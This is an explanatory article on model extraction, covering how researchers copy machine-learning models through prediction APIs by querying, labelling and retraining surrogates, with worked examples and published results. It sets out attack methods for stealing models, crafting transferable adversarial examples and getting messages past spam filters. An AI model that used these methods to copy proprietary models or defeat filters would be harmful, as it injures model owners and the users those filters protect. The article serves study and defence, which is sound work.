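# Model extraction: approximating a target function by querying, labelling and retraining, and what it can recover

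## What is model extraction, and when does a copy count as a good approximation?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the outside, by sending it inputs, recording its answers and building a second model that gives similar answers. For this purpose, a machine-learning model is just a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns an output, often one label from a fixed list of classes. A company that has paid to train such a function usually keeps its internals private and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs and receive answers. The customer never sees the parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the function behaves. But every answer gives some information about the function, and enough answers may determine most of it.

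In model extraction, a copier queries a target model f to build a copy, or surrogate, g. Each query sends one input x to f and returns the answer f(x). Queries cost money, providers cap how many a customer may send, and a long run of strange ones can give the copier away. The copier therefore has a limited number of queries, called the query budget, and must choose inputs within it and construct g so that g(x) is close to f(x), including on inputs never sent. The target need not be a neural network. The literature often calls f the "victim" or "oracle" and g the "substitute". Some definitions of model extraction are broader. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes attempts to infer the target's architecture or to reconstruct samples of its training data.

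Learning theorists had already studied learners that can request the label of any input when Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, applied the idea to spam. Their spammer can send test messages to a filter and sees only whether each one gets through. They proved that, for linear filters with continuous features, the spammer can approximate every weight as closely as desired with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described how to train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which they called distillation. They were not studying attacks, and they credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the method. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied attacks on commercial prediction services. They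 trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, queried them as an outsider would, and obtained surrogates that matched the targets on every input tested, using between 650 and 4,013 queries per model.

### What comes back from a query

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five forms of answer that a model can give to a query. Under label-only access, a classifier that sorts photographs of clothing returns only "coat". It may add its confidence in that label, say 0.83. It may return the k most probable labels with their scores (top-k scores), or the scores for every class. The most informative answer is the logits, the raw numbers z that the model computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax, which gives class i the probability exp(z_i)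 divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits contain slightly more information than a full list of probabilities.

Detailed answers were normal when the field began. Tramèr and colleagues found that in 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values. Services also differ in how much control the copier has over the input. Some accept the exact vector of numbers that the model processes. Others take raw material, such as the text of an email, and convert it to numbers, such as word counts, using a procedure the copier may not know.

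### Four goals, from strictest to loosest

The strictest goal is exact extraction, in which g has the same architecture as f and the same value for every weight. Jagielski and colleagues reject this goal as unachievable, because networks with different weights can behave identically, and no set of answers could then reveal which one the owner has.

Giving up on the weights and keeping the behaviour leads to functional equivalence:

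g(x) = f(x) for every x in X

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, including ones nobody would ever send, such as images of pure static. Agreement with the target on all of X is the most a copier can achieve from inputs and outputs alone.

Fidelity limits the comparison to a stated distribution of inputs, D_F:

fidelity = Pr[ top label of g(x) = top label of f(x) ], with x drawn from D_F

The general definition allows any measure of similarity between two outputs, but Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement. A functionally equivalent surrogate has a fidelity of 1 under every distribution and every such measure. However, a surrogate g with a fidelity of 1 under D_F and label agreement need not be functionally equivalent to f. It may differ from f on inputs where D_F puts no weight, and it may return quite different scores as long as the top label is the same. In practice, D_F can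 leave out most of the input space. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, so fidelity on photographs is much easier to reach than agreement everywhere.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the test inputs were chosen. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on held-out data resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. For a small neural network trained on a census data set, a surrogate built from 1,112 queries agreed with the target on 98.17% of the held-out records and 94.32% of the uniform inputs, so it disagreed roughly three times as often on the uniform inputs.

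Task accuracy is the loosest goal. It uses a distribution D_A over pairs of an input x and its correct label y:

accuracy = Pr[ top label of g(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from D_A

The target does not appear in this formula. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity, which measures agreement with the target's answers, from accuracy, which measures agreement with the ground truth. A copier who wants accuracy uses f as a cheap source of mostly correct labels, and could pay people for the labels instead.

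Fidelity is a stronger requirement than accuracy. If g agrees with f on a share F of the task's inputs, g's accuracy can be at most 1 − F lower than f's. For example, a surrogate with 99% fidelity to a target that is 90% accurate must be at least 89% accurate. High accuracy gives a much looser guarantee of fidelity.

### Why a better classifier can be a worse copy

Suppose a task has two classes, the target errs on 10% of inputs and the surrogate on 8%. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the models agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. They disagree exactly where one of them errs alone. Let b be the share of inputs on which both err. The target then errs alone on 10% − b and the surrogate on 8% − b, which gives

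fidelity = 100% − (10% − b) − (8% − b) = 82% + 2b

The overlap b must be between 0% and 8%, the surrogate's total error. So even with both accuracies fixed, fidelity can be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only target wrong | Only surrogate wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Statistically independent | 0.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 83.6% |
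| All surrogate errors shared | 8% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

Two good but independent classifiers would agree on about 84% of inputs, close to the bottom of the range, because both are usually right. A raw fidelity of 84% is therefore no evidence of copying here.

If the target errs on 10% of inputs, a flawless surrogate disagrees with it on exactly those inputs, so its fidelity is 90%. A surrogate that errs on 12% of inputs, repeating all of the target's mistakes, has a fidelity of 98%. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, illustrate this with lines that separate points on a plane. The target line misclassifies four points. A second line that misclassifies the same four is a faithful copy, while a third that classifies every point correctly is more accurate but less faithful.

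One might suspect that this matters little once both models are very good. The measurements suggest otherwise. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, on photographs of house numbers with ten classes, the target was 97.36% accurate and a surrogate trained with 4,000 queries was 97.07% accurate. As a replacement for the target it was nearly perfect. Its fidelity on the test images was 97.61%. A hypothetical flawless classifier would have scored 97.36% on the same measure, because it would differ from the target only on the target's errors. By that yardstick the surrogate had picked up rather little of what was peculiar to the target, as opposed to what was true of house numbers. (With more than two classes both models can be wrong in different ways, which lowers fidelity further for a given overlap. The limits of 82% and 98% in the example stay where they are.)

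### What the copy is for

The copier's purpose determines which of these measures matters. Someone who wants a cheap substitute wants accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the target's mistakes. The savings can be considerable. For logistic regression, a simple model that weighs up the input features, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The number of queries depended on the number of features, not on how much data the owner had trained on. Copying could therefore prevent a provider from recovering its training costs through fees per prediction.

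A copier who is preparing another attack generally needs fidelity. For example, the attacker can use the surrogate, whose internals are open, to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. More of these examples work on the target if the two models misclassify the same inputs, so the surrogate needs to match the target on altered inputs. For membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, fidelity matters on natural data, including outliers.

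Extraction can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. An earlier method needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct a recognisable face for one person, or about 800,000 for all 40. They extracted a surrogate with 41,216 queries and used it to reconstruct all 40 faces, which looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

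An attacker may not need a good copy, though. Lowd and Meek say that their spammer only wants to get a message past the filter with few changes, and has no interest in modelling the filter perfectly. They proved that when every feature is either present or absent, even working out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The spammer can still efficiently find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

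Model extraction can also be used to explain or audit a model, in which case the person copying the model may well be its owner. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks to build decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of readable tests. They capped each tree at 15 tests. Such a surrogate is deliberately simpler than its target, and its accuracy on the true labels is a poor guide to its value, because a tree that corrected the network's mistakes would misdescribe the network.

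In their results, the tree for a heart-disease task was 81.8% accurate and agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases. Another task was to recognise promoters, which are stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. The tree for that task was more accurate than the heart-disease tree, at 87.6%, but agreed with its network on only 85.7% of cases. The networks were 84.5% and 90.6% accurate, respectively. If we treat both as two-class tasks, the arithmetic of the worked example implies that the heart-disease tree reproduced about nine-tenths of its network's errors. The promoter tree reproduced only about two-fifths, so someone studying it to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them.

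### Extraction and distillation

Training a surrogate on the target's answers is a form of what Hinton and colleagues called distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Their central idea was to train on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, instead of on single labels, because the probabilities of the wrong answers are also informative. For example, if the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a slightly higher probability of being a 3 than a 7, the student can learn something about shapes that it couldn't learn from the label "2" alone.

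Since a confident teacher gives these wrong answers tiny probabilities, Hinton and colleagues divide each logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more influence on training. The student trains at the same temperature and afterwards runs at T = 1. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without regularisation on the ordinary labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20.

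An outsider can take the same training step without access to the logits if the API returns every probability. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. Jagielski and colleagues did this in their attack, with T = 1.5. But an owner who distils has the teacher's logits and usually its training data, and is limited only by computing costs, whereas an outsider has only what the API returns and must find suitable inputs.

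The aims can also differ. Hinton and colleagues prioritised the student's accuracy over its fidelity to the teacher. They found that adding a term for the correct labels to the training loss helped, because a small student cannot match the teacher exactly and does better to err towards the correct answer.

Distillation can be done with or without the consent of the model's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as "widely used and legitimate" and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), covering them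 for *Fortune*, placed them in a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

Some extraction involves no distillation. For certain kinds of model, the copier can treat each answer as an equation in the unknown parameters and solve for them, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regression.

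## How does the loop of querying, labelling and retraining work?

A copier who cannot solve for the target's parameters can still learn the target from examples. They could send one large batch of inputs, record the labels and train once. It is often better to work in rounds, because a half-trained surrogate gives some indication of which answers would help most next. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, give a general version of this loop for neural networks. For a target f, a surrogate g and a budget of b queries, it runs roughly as follows:

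1. Collect a small set of initial inputs, either real examples or random points.
2. Send them to f and store each input with its answer in a data set L.
3. Choose an architecture and training settings for g, and train g on L.
4. Generate new inputs, usually with the help of g and L.
5. Send some or all of the new inputs to f and add the answers to L.
6. Train g again on the whole of L.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the budget b runs out or a fixed number of rounds is over, then keep g.

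Methods differ mostly in step 4. Machine-learning researchers call it active learning when the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. The choice can matter a lot, as a very small example shows.

### A hidden threshold

Suppose the target takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns "yes" if x is at least 0.37 and "no" otherwise. The copier knows there is one threshold but not where it is. After a few queries, the threshold must lie between the largest input that got a "no" and the smallest that got a "yes". The copier sets the surrogate's threshold at the midpoint of that interval. The midpoint is also the input whose label is most uncertain, so the copier queries it next.

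| Query | Input | Answer | Threshold lies between | Width | Average width with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.375 | yes | 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | no | 0.3125 and 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.379 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | no | 0.34375 and 0.375 | 0.03125 | 0.322 |

After five queries the surrogate's threshold is about 0.359. It disagrees with the target only on inputs between 0.359 and 0.37, so its fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs is about 98.9%. The surrogate was closer after two queries, when its threshold was 0.375, and the third query made it worse. The copier cannot know this and can rely only on the width of the interval.

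The last column gives the average width if the copier draws the same number of inputs uniformly at random. For n random queries and a threshold at 0.37 it is

(2 − 0.37^(n+1) − 0.63^(n+1)) / (n + 1)

Five random queries leave an interval about ten times as wide as five midpoint queries do. A random query that falls outside the remaining interval is wasted because the copier already knows the answer there, and this happens more often as the interval narrows. To reach a width of 0.001, the copier needs 10 midpoint queries or, on average, about 2,000 random ones.

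A real target model can have hundreds of input features. Its decision boundary (the set of points where its label changes) is then a surface, which may be curved. Halving an interval along one line finds only one point on that surface.

### Uniform, line-search and adaptive retraining

Tramèr and colleagues tested three ways of using m queries on targets that return only labels. Their baseline, uniform retraining, draws all m inputs at random from the input space and trains once. It has no loop because no answer influences a later query.

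Line-search retraining applies the threshold search in many dimensions. If the target labels two inputs differently, its label must change somewhere on the line between them, and repeated halving finds a point close to the change. The copier collects many such points, without using the surrogate to choose inputs, and then trains the surrogate on all the queried inputs. Lowd and Meek had used line searches against linear spam filters, but they calculated the filter's weights from the boundary points. Training a surrogate instead makes the method usable for other types of target.

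In adaptive retraining, the copier divides a budget of m queries into r rounds of m/r queries, so 1,000 queries over 10 rounds gives 100 per round. The first 100 inputs are random. After training the surrogate on them, the copier picks the next 100 along the surrogate's decision boundary, where the surrogate is least certain, has the target label them, and retrains. Early on, the surrogate's boundary will often be in the wrong place, and retraining on the target's labels moves it towards the target's boundary.

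| Target | Best strategy | Average queries per model | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | Adaptive | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression, several classes | Adaptive | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | Adaptive | 2,050 | over 99% |
| Neural network | Little difference | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data, 98.24% on uniform inputs |

(Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.)

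For the linear targets, both strategies that search for the boundary clearly beat random queries. With small budgets, adaptive retraining also beat Lowd and Meek's specialised attack. That attack did better once the budget allowed a line search in every dimension, which took about 2,050 queries on average. It requires free control over the features, so it fails when the service converts raw inputs into features itself. Under that restriction, models extracted by adaptive retraining still agreed with the target almost as often.

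With several classes, line search did no better than random queries. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the searches were spread too thinly over several boundaries. Neither strategy helped much on neural networks with the numbers of queries they tried, even though the networks were small. They used an average of 108,200 queries at 100 per parameter, which implies about 1,100 parameters. The adaptive method might have beaten random queries if given more of them, but they doubted that copying would then still be cheaper than paying for predictions honestly. The clear gains from active learning in these experiments are therefore for simple models, and the threshold example is not a reason to expect an exponential reduction in queries on a deep network.

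All of these attacks needed far more queries than calculating the model from its confidence values, which took about one-fiftieth as many queries as Lowd and Meek's method on linear models. Hiding the confidence values increased the number of queries needed to copy a model but did not prevent copying.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

Uniform sampling is a poor starting point for images because a random grid of pixels looks like static. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried querying with random noise and found that their surrogates did not learn from it. They instead started with a small set of realistic images and altered them in directions computed from the surrogate.

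The method uses the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives, for each class, how fast the surrogate's score changes as each pixel changes. For an image x, the copier takes the row for the label f(x) that the target assigned, keeps only the sign of each entry (+1 or −1), and moves every pixel by a step λ in that direction. If S_k is the set of inputs in round k, the next set is

S_(k+1) = S_k ∪ { x + λ · sign( J_g(x)[f(x)] ) : x in S_k }

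The target labels the new images and the copier trains the surrogate again from scratch. The idea is that the copier needs more examples where the output varies most. In the formula as printed, a positive λ moves the image towards a higher score for its current label. Juuti and colleagues describe the same step using the gradient of the training loss, which moves the image the opposite way. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate approximated the target better when they reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, perhaps because repeated steps in one direction eventually push pixel values outside the valid range.

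Their main target was a handwritten-digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. When they started from 150 digits from a standard test set, with λ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 24.86% before augmentation to 65.38% after two rounds and 81.20% after six. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it rose from 18.70% to 67.00%.

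These surrogates are poor classifiers, but Papernot and colleagues wanted them for crafting adversarial examples, and they worked well for that. At a fairly strong distortion, the target misclassified 84.24% of the examples crafted on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those crafted on the second. On traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy fooled the target about as often as, or more often than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. The researchers conclude that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial examples transfer.

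Each round doubles the set, so k rounds of augmentation starting from n inputs require n · 2^k queries, or 6,400 for 100 inputs and six rounds. To use fewer queries, the copier can let the set double for the first s rounds and then augment only a random sample of c inputs per round, which reduces the total to n · 2^s + c · (k − s). With n = 100, s = 3, c = 400 and k = 6, the total is 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries. Papernot and colleagues report that this sampling did not significantly reduce the surrogate's accuracy.

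### When one decision leads to the next

In the methods so far, the answer to one query does not affect which inputs the surrogate will receive in use. This changes if the target is a policy, a function that maps the current state of a system to an action. For example, a driving policy takes the view of the road and returns a steering angle, which affects the view a moment later.

An obvious way to copy such a policy is to train the surrogate on recorded states and actions from the target's driving, but the surrogate's errors then compound. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain hardly any states near the edge. The surrogate will at some point make a small mistake and drift towards the edge, where it has little training data and is likely to make another mistake.

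Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let T be the horizon, meaning the number of steps in a run, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. If the surrogate g differs from the target f with probability ε on states that the target visits, then

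J(g) ≤ J(f) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of the horizon T because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps afterwards. The bound is tight, since on some problems the expected number of spoiled steps does grow with T². At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, an error rate of one in a thousand decisions can spoil up to 10 of the 100 steps on average.

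Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a retraining loop with on-policy sampling, which means that the training inputs come from the learner's own current behaviour. In the first round the target acts, and the copier trains a surrogate on the result. From then on the surrogate acts, makes its mistakes and reaches whatever states they lead to. The target supplies the action that it would have taken in each of those states. The copier adds these pairs to all the earlier data, retrains, and at the end keeps the surrogate that does best on validation runs. For one of the surrogates from N rounds, Ross and colleagues prove that

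J(g) ≤ J(f) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The extra cost now grows linearly with the horizon. Leaving that constant aside, the example above gives 0.1 · u instead of 10 for the same error rate.

The improvement depends on several conditions, of which the most important is probably the size of u, the largest amount a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over again straight afterwards. If the target can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. If the copier cares only about agreement and counts each disagreement with the target as a cost of 1, u cannot exceed 1.

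Unlike ε, the error ε_N is the average error of the best available surrogate over the states from all N rounds, including the odd ones that bad early surrogates reached. A type of model that is too simple to imitate the target in all those states will have a high ε_N however long the loop runs. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to u · T, and the bound in this form assumes unlimited runs per round. The proof also requires a training loss that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which holds for some linear models but not for deep networks in general. Finally, the target must be available to label any state the surrogate reaches, which is possible with query access but not with a fixed set of recordings.

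Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to imitate a human player's steering in a kart racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Training on more recordings of the human's own laps brought no improvement, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, the target was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Surrogates trained on its runs got stuck when they ended up right against an obstacle, because their data didn't include that position. DAgger added those positions to the training set, and the surrogates learned to get free.

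The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a model recognizes a word letter by letter and uses each prediction to help with the next. Accuracy per letter was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous decision affects only 26 of the 154 input features here, so a mistake changes what comes next much less.

### Growing a tree to explain the target

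The loop can also produce a surrogate for people to read. TREPAN, the algorithm with which Craven and Shavlik turned neural networks into decision trees, grows one tree step by step and uses the unfinished tree to decide where to query. For each node n at the end of a branch, it calculates

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

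To choose the test for that node, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path leading there, and has the network label them. This solves a common problem with decision trees. When a tree learns from a fixed data set, every test divides the data further, so the tests near the bottom are based on very few examples. The heart-disease data had only 303 records, but TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs for every test. Its trees were more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. The difference was almost 11 percentage points on heart disease. It was slight on a task of finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, but there TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155. TREPAN's tests were more complicated, however, because it allows conditions such as "at least two of these three".

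One weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, using that feature's distribution in the training data. The artificial patients can therefore combine an age and a blood pressure that rarely occur together, and the tree may use some of its few tests on such cases.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees from policies, which were neural networks trained by trial and error to earn rewards. They wanted to prove things about the resulting controller, which is very hard for a deep network and much easier for a tree. They began with DAgger but found that its trees were far larger than necessary, because DAgger treats all mistakes as equally serious. In cart-pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, a wrong push hardly matters when the pole is steady but loses all the remaining reward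 when the pole is about to fall.

Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore also uses the target's Q-function, which gives the total reward Q(s, a) to expect from taking action a in state s and following the target afterwards. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected reward if the target chooses the action. The weight is thus the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. If V(s) is 100 and the worst action would still yield 98, the weight is 2. If the worst action would yield 10, the weight is 90. In every round, VIPER collects and labels states as DAgger does, then draws a training sample in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, so the second state would turn up 45 times as often as the first.

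This requires more than label-only access. If the target has no Q-function but gives a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead. For models with a convex loss, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound without the factor u, although the weighted error in that bound still depends on how severe the mistakes are. VIPER trains decision trees, which have no such loss, so it has no guarantee and the evidence for it is experimental.

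The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth of the size of DAgger's, and earned perfect reward on cart-pole and two versions of the game Pong. For the simpler Pong, Bastani and colleagues could check whether the tree ever loses. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so they could use linear inequalities to express the claim that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. A solver could then test the claim for every possible start. It found a start from which the tree lost, although the tree had played perfectly in ordinary runs. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. Such a proof covers the tree and not the network it came from, so it is useful only if the tree is run in place of the network.

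The trees are less convincing as explanations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head. The trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Some targets also do not suit trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree can only approximate the target poorly, the extracted policy performs poorly too. More rounds of querying would not help much then, because the error comes from using a tree as the surrogate, not from a lack of labels.

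## Which inputs should be queried, and how much does the copier's own data contribute?

Random inputs are of little use for copying an image classifier, as Papernot and colleagues found. When Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried Tramèr and colleagues' approach on complex image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*, their surrogates did no better than guessing. The copier needs inputs on which the target's answers reveal something about the task. These can be data similar to the target's training data, natural data collected for another purpose, or synthetic inputs from a generator.

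The experiments below used between 250 and 20 million queries. Much of that difference comes from what the copier already had before querying. The experiments are old, dating from 2019 to 2023, though researchers still used some of these attacks as test cases in 2026.

### Data like the target's

The attack that needs the fewest queries comes from Jagielski and colleagues. Their copier has many unlabelled images of the kind the target classifies, and queries the target for labels on only a few. It then trains the surrogate on all the images by semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled data together. In the method they chose, MixMatch, the surrogate predicts labels for the unlabelled images during training and learns from these predictions as well as from the target's labels. It also trains on altered copies of the images. Roughly, the surrogate learns from the unlabelled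 images which pictures belong together, so it needs only a few of the target's labels to name the groups.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. The target was 95.75% accurate. The surrogates reached the following accuracies:

| Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised training | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
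| MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries did better than 4,000 queries with plain supervised training. But the copier in this experiment already had all 50,000 of the target's training images and lacked only the labels, so 250 is the number of labels it needed, not the number of images.

In a second experiment, the copier could not have had the target's training data, a billion Instagram images that were not public. The target, a network with 193 million parameters, chose the correct class for 84.2% of test images on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The copier sent it ImageNet photographs and ignored their human labels. Jagielski and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the surrogate beat the same kind of network trained on those labels.

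Training on the target's labels gave slightly higher accuracy than training on human labels. With a tenth of the photographs, or about 130,000 queries, the best surrogate was 64.5% accurate. It was also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no labels and so could use the remaining photographs. Training on human labels gave 62.5% with this extra task and 61.2% without it. When the copier queried the target on all 1.3 million photographs, the correct class was among the surrogate's top five predictions for 94.26% of test images, compared with 93.70% for training on human labels and 97.2% for the target itself.

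The target's answers were better than human labels, by 2 percentage points in the first comparison and about half a point in the second. The surrogate with 64.5% accuracy was still almost 20 points below its target. The copy gained very little of what the target had learned from a billion images, and most of the copy's ability could have come from ImageNet alone.

### Unrelated photographs

Orekondy and colleagues gave their copier much less. It does not know the target's purpose, what its classes mean or what data its owner trained it on. It sends the target photographs from a large public collection and trains a surrogate on the probabilities the target returns. Most of these photographs show nothing the target was built to recognise. A classifier of bird species, given a photograph of a lorry, still has to divide its probability among birds, and that division carries some information about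 which features it responds to.

They copied four classifiers, using 60,000 queries for each. One classifier grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-point scale. For comparison, they also trained copies by querying each classifier with its own training images.

| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Surrogate: target's own training images | Surrogate: random ImageNet images | Surrogate: adaptively chosen ImageNet images |
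|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Retinopathy grades | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Random photographs worked surprisingly well. Even the retinopathy surrogate's accuracy was far above the 20% expected from guessing, although ImageNet has none of the retinopathy classes. Orekondy and colleagues also report that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API cost about $30. But the target's own training images gave better results in every case, and the copier needed fewer of them. The roughly 6,000 training images in the bird data set gave a more accurate surrogate than ten times as many ImageNet photographs.

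The last column shows results for a strategy that learns which photographs to send. The copier sorts its photographs by their public labels, such as "indigo bunting" or "ladder", and keeps a probability of drawing from each label. After each batch it calculates a reward, and if the reward is above the recent average, it raises the probability of the label it drew from. One reward is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. If the target gives an image 0.90 for one class and 0.05 for the next, the reward is 0.85. The idea is that a confident target has probably seen similar images in training. Some rewards favour variety among the predicted classes, and others favour images on which the surrogate still disagrees with the target.

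The adaptive strategy tested by Orekondy and colleagues is almost the opposite of adaptive retraining, which queries inputs where the surrogate is least certain. Their copier looks for the kinds of images the target was built to classify, and the strategy helped most when the pool contained such images. In one test, the pool of 2.2 million images included the target's own training images. For the bird classifier, the adaptive copier needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. When the pool was ImageNet or another public collection, Orekondy and colleagues call the savings in queries marginal, with a few exceptions. They also write that the strategy improved accuracy consistently, but their retinopathy results contradict this. They had noticed that the retinopathy target was confident about every image, which made the reward useless for choosing queries.

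The copier also had an advantage that the query count doesn't reflect. Both target and surrogate started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the surrogate could recognise shapes and textures before its first query, in much the same way as the target. Pretraining seems to matter a good deal. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the attack under similar assumptions. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even with a different architecture, provided that target and surrogate were both pretrained.

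### Choosing from a public pool

Even with a fixed pool, the copier can try to choose better queries from it. ActiveThief (Pal et al., 2020) combines public data with active learning and uses the target's full probabilities. Karmakar and Basu (2023) say in *Marich* that such attacks use 10,000 queries just to get started. They wanted an attack that needs fewer queries and works when the target returns only labels.

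Marich first queries a small random sample and trains a surrogate on the answers. In each later round it narrows down the rest of the pool in three steps:

1. It keeps the B inputs for which the surrogate's probabilities have the highest entropy, which means that they are spread most evenly over the classes.
2. It calculates how the entropy would change if each feature of the input changed, groups inputs for which this pattern is similar, and keeps a share γ₁ from near the centres of the groups. This avoids spending queries on near-duplicates.
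3. It keeps a share γ₂ of those, choosing inputs on which surrogate and target probably disagree.

In the third step, the copier cannot know the target's answer to a new candidate before sending the query. Marich therefore finds the already queried inputs where the surrogate fits the target's answers worst, and picks the new candidates closest to them. With B = 1,000, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.2, for example, it would send 100 queries per round.

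Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice and four standard active-learning rules, all with the same query budget. One target was a logistic regression model that recognised handwritten digits with 90.82% accuracy. Querying it with 1,863 images of handwritten letters, Marich produced a surrogate with 73.98% accuracy on digits, while the best of the other rules reached 52.60%. Better-chosen queries can raise a surrogate's accuracy by about 21 percentage points when everything else is equal.

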